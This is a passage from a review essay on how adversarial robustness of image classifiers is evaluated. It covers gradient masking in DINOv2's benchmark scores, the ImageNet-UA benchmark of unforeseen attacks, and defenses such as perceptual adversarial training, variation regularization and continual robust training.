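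Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, notes that gradient masking can happen by accident, and that attacks can fail because gradients are tiny or noisy as well as because they are misleading. One sign of masking is that accuracy stays high when the attacker is allowed much larger perturbations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defense that kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by half its full range, which should have defeated any model.

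DINOv2 shows a milder form of this. When the L∞ limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255, its accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while that of an L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9%.

Later work supports the suspicion that the 2023 attack was weak. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) attacked the same size of DINOv2 on ImageNet with PGD at 8/255 and reduced its accuracy to 0.3%, compared with 14.4% in the 2023 results, despite using 30 steps instead of 50. Two other papers report similar results with smaller DINOv2 models on other datasets. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) reduced accuracy to 0% with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) did so at only 3/255. Step size alone probably doesn't explain the difference,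 because the 2024 paper used steps about twice as large as those in the 2023 tests and the 2026 paper used steps about a quarter as large.

The eight core attacks behind UA2 also rely on PGD, so DINOv2's score of 27.7 may be inflated too. This is an inference, because Kaufmann and colleagues used AutoAttack only on the L∞ attack. Another hint is that DINOv2's accuracy against JPEG, Snow, Pixel and Glitch is between 14% and 18%, close to its L∞ accuracy under PGD. That could be a coincidence, or PGD could be getting stuck on the same one in seven images whatever the attack. If PGD is getting stuck this way, removing about 14 points from each of the eight accuracies would lower UA2 to around 14, well below the L∞-trained ViT-base. Even a much smaller correction would move DINOv2 out of first place.

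The benchmark requires defenders to let the tester compute gradients, but this doesn't rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models that resist both PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks because of masking. Running AutoAttack's improved optimizer on the core attacks would be a better check, and it should be feasible because those attacks' settings are already subject to L∞ or L2 limits.

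If DINOv2's score is inflated, the claim about progress in computer vision is weaker but still has support. ConvNeXt-V2-large and Swin-base score 19.2 and 15.2, far above the ordinary ResNet-50's 1.6. PGD brings both models down to 0.0% on L∞, which is some evidence that their gradients are not misleading the attack. But their gains are uneven across attacks, and both still score 0.0% against JPEG and under 5% against Snow.

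The claim is better supported for distortions that nobody has optimized against the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on random changes, geometric masks, corruptions and shifts in artistic style, none of which used gradients. The largest DINOv2 did best, misclassifying only 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly before the changes. Across all the models, this error rate was 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, had the best ImageNet-C result among the models compared in *DINOv3* (2025).

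Self-supervised pretraining by itself appears to help only modestly against optimized attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised models with a supervised one, mostly using ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet images. The best self-supervised model averaged 40.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.5% for the supervised model. Three of the seven, including the original DINO, scored slightly below the supervised model. If DINOv2 is more robust than older models, its scale and choice of training data probably matter at least as much as the lack of labels.

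## How far has the test changed the way robustness is evaluated?

The usual way of testing a defense has changed little. Later researchers have adopted Kang and colleagues' argument and several of their attacks, but have mostly ignored their scores.

Some of the ideas also predate August 2019. In the 2020 version, Kang and colleagues say that ImageNet-UA follows several recommendations from a guide by Nicholas Carlini and others, such as testing at several distortion sizes and against a wider range of attacks. In 2018, Tom Brown and others launched the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, which dropped the Lp limit. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi cite both that challenge and UAR as work that raised the problem of defending against more general attacks.

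### Perceptual Adversarial Training

Laidlaw and colleagues cite Kang et al. for the finding that defenses rarely work against unforeseen attacks. They propose training on every change too slight for a person to notice, rather than on one narrow attack.

Nobody has an exact formula for what people notice, so they estimate it with a neural network. They run an image x through the network, rescale the activations at each layer and join them into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two images is then

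d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂

Other researchers had introduced this measure, LPIPS, in 2018. Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) is adversarial training that limits the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, instead of the Lp distance between their pixels.

The group checked the measure by showing people pairs of images for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the attacks people noticed more often had larger LPIPS distances, with a correlation of 0.94.

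The table shows some of the group's results on ImageNet-100. StAdv is an earlier warping attack, and ReColor shifts an image's colors. The last column counts an image only if the model withstands all five test attacks, which also include L∞ and L2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
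| PAT | 72.6 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

PAT more than doubles the best earlier result against all five attacks without training on any of them. Its advantage over L2 training comes mainly from the warping and recoloring attacks. Against JPEG, the only one of the five that comes from Kang et al., L2 training does slightly better.

It is debatable how unforeseen these test attacks are. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their perceptual attack could fool a model on nearly every image where an L2 or StAdv attack succeeded, so a model trained on the perceptual attack has already been trained on something at least as hard. This is a strength of the defense, since the designer doesn't need a list of attacks, but it makes the test less demanding than it looks. PAT is also not designed to resist changes that people can see. Laidlaw and colleagues put adversarial stickers outside their threat model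 for this reason, and most fog and snow would fall outside it too.

### Variation regularization

PAT gives no formal reason to expect robustness to carry over to an attack outside its limit. Dai and colleagues tried to supply one in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). They credit Kang et al. with first using the term "unforeseen attack" and say that nobody had formally defined it. The 2020 version of ImageNet-UA defines it in words, but not mathematically.

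In their definition, S(x) is the set of images that the training attack can make from x, and T(x) is the set that the real attacker can make. The attacker is unforeseen if T(x) contains everything in S(x) and more. This is narrower than Kang et al.'s definition. If a designer trains on L2 noise, an attacker who can only add fog doesn't count as unforeseen, but one who can choose between fog and L2 noise does.

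Dai and colleagues want to limit L_T(f) − L_S(f), the extra loss that model f suffers when it faces T instead of S. They split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final part g, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h under T measures how far the attacker can move the features:

V(h, T) = average over images x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, for x₁ and x₂ in T(x)

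They then prove that

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how much g can magnify a change in the features, and ρ limits how much the loss can magnify a change in the class scores. The proof rests on a simple observation. The worst image in S(x) is also in T(x), so its features can't be further from those of the worst image in T(x) than the maximum distance above. The rest of the model can magnify that distance by at most ρσ.

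The designer can't measure V(h, T) because T is unknown. The argument therefore also requires an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 and V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)). If such a function exists, reducing variation under the known attack also lowers the upper bound on variation under the unknown one.

The argument depends on whether it exists. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for a class of linear feature extractors facing Lp attacks. For neural networks, they offer measurements from 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 models, using only L∞ and L2 attacks. A straight line with a fairly small slope bounded all the points. This is encouraging for Lp attacks but is weak evidence about fog or warping, which change an image in different ways. They also acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

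The defense, variation regularization, adds λ times the variation under the training attack to the usual adversarial training loss. In one CIFAR-10 test, it raised an L2-trained model's accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% against an attacker who could use either L2 noise or StAdv, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. For an L∞-trained model, accuracy against all the attacks together rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

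### Both defenses on the 2023 benchmark

Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT, alone and with variation regularization, on a version of their benchmark that uses ImageNet-100. All the models are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L∞ (8/255) | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| L2 (4,800/255) | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation regularization | 69.4 | 29.5 |

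PAT's lead over L2 training is only 1.2 points, small enough that another training run might reverse it. The paper's main text gives the best Lp score as 22.6 instead of 25.0, which would triple the lead, but the full results support the smaller lead. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests, PAT averaged 46.4% against attacks it hadn't trained on, 15 points more than L2 training.

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. UA2 includes JPEG, which L2 training already handles well, and many of its other attacks add visible polygons, snow or stripes. PAT still looks like the better choice, since its clean accuracy is 3.4 points higher than the L2 model's. Variation regularization raises UA2 by another 3.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

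### MultiRobustBench

Three of the nine attack types in *MultiRobustBench*, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 2023, come from Kang et al.: Elastic and two versions of JPEG. The website can also show results for Snow, Fog and Gabor, but they don't affect the ranking. The main score divides a model's accuracy by the reference accuracy at each attack size before averaging, which gives strong attacks more weight than they have in UAR.

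Dai and colleagues also disagree with testing only on held-out attacks. A real attacker can use old methods as well as new ones, so they consider it more realistic to test on both. Testing on both makes sense for choosing a model to deploy, but it is less useful for finding out whether a defense generalizes, because good results on familiar attacks can offset poor results on new ones.

Elastic was one of the most informative attacks on the leaderboard. None of the sixteen models scored above 38.5 against it, on a scale where 100 would match a small network trained on warping. In a separate experiment, the group followed models through PAT training and found that the average score generally rose with more training while the worst-case score fell. Of the individual attack types, only Elastic had a worst-case score that fell, so longer training would have looked harmless without it.

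Other common advice from Lp testing also failed to hold. Larger networks often do better against Lp attacks, but in the PAT experiments ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally beat ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score to 69.1, higher than that of any model on the leaderboard, but left the worst-case score about the same.

The two defenses built for unforeseen attacks lead the worst-case ranking. PAT with variation regularization scores 3.30 and PAT alone scores 3.04, each with clean accuracy of about 72%. Both worst-case scores are too low to be of much practical use, and neither defense is in the top three for average performance. Dai and colleagues describe the 3.30 as 3.3% robustness in *Position*, their 2024 paper on resilience, but the score is a percentage of the reference model's accuracy, so the defended model's actual accuracy must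 be lower.

### Updating a model after deployment

*Position* relies heavily on that worst-case result to argue for adversarial resilience. It disagrees with Kang et al. about the goal. Their benchmark rewards a model that withstands new attacks from the start, while resilience also requires a fast recovery.

Recovery is difficult when the defender has only the attacked images. Those images lack correct labels, and an attacker who knows that the model learns from them can send misleading ones to corrupt it. Dai and colleagues therefore propose starting with an easier case, where the defender learns how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper, and can generate training examples. They suggest that the same approach could help with jailbreaks, inputs that get around a language model's safeguards, but they report no experiments of any kind.

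In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) built a defense for the easier problem. They train a model on one attack for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then fine-tune it for ten more each time a new attack appears. This fine-tuning can make the model less robust to earlier attacks. In one CIFAR-10 test, fine-tuning an L2-trained model on StAdv alone lowered its accuracy against L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%.

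To limit forgetting, the group adds a penalty based on how far an attack can move the model's class scores from their values on the clean image. They prove that the gap in loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the two attacks' distances, plus an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. Unlike the 2022 result, this bound holds even if neither attack includes the other, so it covers an attacker who can only add fog. But the sum includes the new attack's distance, which the defender can't measure in advance.

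When the penalty was used in both initial training and fine-tuning, accuracy against L2 fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. After training on four attacks in sequence, the best penalized model withstood all four on 34.9% of images. Training from scratch on all four reached 37.4% but took 61 hours instead of 27. The penalized model had the better average, but training from scratch did better on the other two datasets.

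The group also tested models on the eight core attacks from the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, at medium size, before any fine-tuning. The last column below averages those eight results.

| Initial training | Clean accuracy | StAdv | ReColor | Eight core attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 49.6 |
| L2 with the 2025 penalty | 89.6 | 17.4 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| L2 with variation regularization | 90.0 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 52.5 |
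| L∞ | 85.5 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 51.4 |
| L∞ with the 2025 penalty | 83.2 | 19.5 | 61.0 | 51.3 |
| L∞ with variation regularization | 82.6 | 19.0 | 62.1 | 51.9 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that regularization improves robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their average over all twelve attacks supports this, but most of the improvement comes from StAdv and ReColor. On the eight core attacks, regularization adds about two points to L2 training and nothing to L∞ training. Testing only on StAdv and ReColor, as many earlier experiments did, would have made these methods look much better.

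The plain L∞ model averages 51.4 on the eight attacks, about ten points above a similar model in the 2023 paper, although both papers report medium sizes. The reason for the difference isn't clear, so it is safer to compare scores within each paper than between them.

### What spread and what did not

Later papers have adopted the attacks more widely than the scores. PAT's tests used JPEG, *MultiRobustBench* added Elastic, and the 2025 paper used all eight core attacks. None of these papers used mUAR or UA2 as its main measure. They report plain averages, their own ratios, or accuracy against all attacks together. Accuracy against all attacks together shows how often an attacker who can choose among methods would succeed, which mUAR and UA2 cannot show.

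The benchmark also has a narrow base of users. Dai is the lead author and Prateek Mittal of Princeton University the senior author of the 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers, so these papers are better evidence of one group's sustained interest than of wide adoption. Citations can also be hard to trace. The 2025 paper cites the benchmark as "Kaufmann et al., 2019", which combines the lead author of the 2023 version with the date of the first.

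Routine testing has changed much less. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, four months after ImageNet-UA first appeared. It ranked more than 120 models on L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The corruptions go beyond Lp limits, but nobody optimizes them against the model, and they come from a line of work separate from the 2019 paper. The leaderboard had no category for optimized fog, snow or warping, though its creators left room for extensions.

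RobustBench's main contribution was to make Lp testing more reliable. It uses AutoAttack, which in a large comparison had found lower robustness than the original papers reported for almost every defense. This solved a problem that many researchers already recognized and gave them one number to compare on a familiar threat model. To use ImageNet-UA, researchers had to adopt a new threat model, new attacks and a new score, all of which changed in 2023.

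In 2025, Dai and colleagues still described robust training as typically aimed at specific attack types, such as Lp attacks of a fixed size. They were proposing an alternative, so they had some reason to stress how narrow the usual practice is, but their description closely matches what Kang et al. objected to in 2019.

### Adaptive attacks

Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, saw that defenders might start tuning their models to AutoAttack. They therefore invite outside researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to have overestimated a model's robustness. Testers design an adaptive attack for a particular defense after studying how that defense works.

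Adaptive testing and held-out testing catch different failures. An adaptive tester usually accepts the defense's stated limit, such as an L∞ change of 8/255, and looks for a better way to search within it. This can expose a defense that seemed to work only because standard attacks searched badly. ImageNet-UA keeps a standard search but changes how the attacker may alter the image, which can expose a defense that works within its stated limit but fails against other kinds of change.

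The model trained on the largest L∞ attacks in 2020 is an example of the second failure. A better-designed L∞ attack might have lowered its high L∞ score, but could not have shown how badly it did against the other attacks. Held-out attacks can show this, but they can miss gradient masking, which can make a model look robust to all of them, as may have happened with DINOv2.

Adaptive attacks take skilled work on each defense, and two testers may get different results. A fixed set of held-out attacks is easier to run and its results are easier to compare, so it suits a leaderboard better. *MultiRobustBench* combines some strengths of both approaches by using two of AutoAttack's components for its Lp attacks and standard searches for most of the others. It focuses on models without random behavior, zero gradients or an optimization loop at test time, because Dai and colleagues warn that their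 attacks may misjudge models with any of these.
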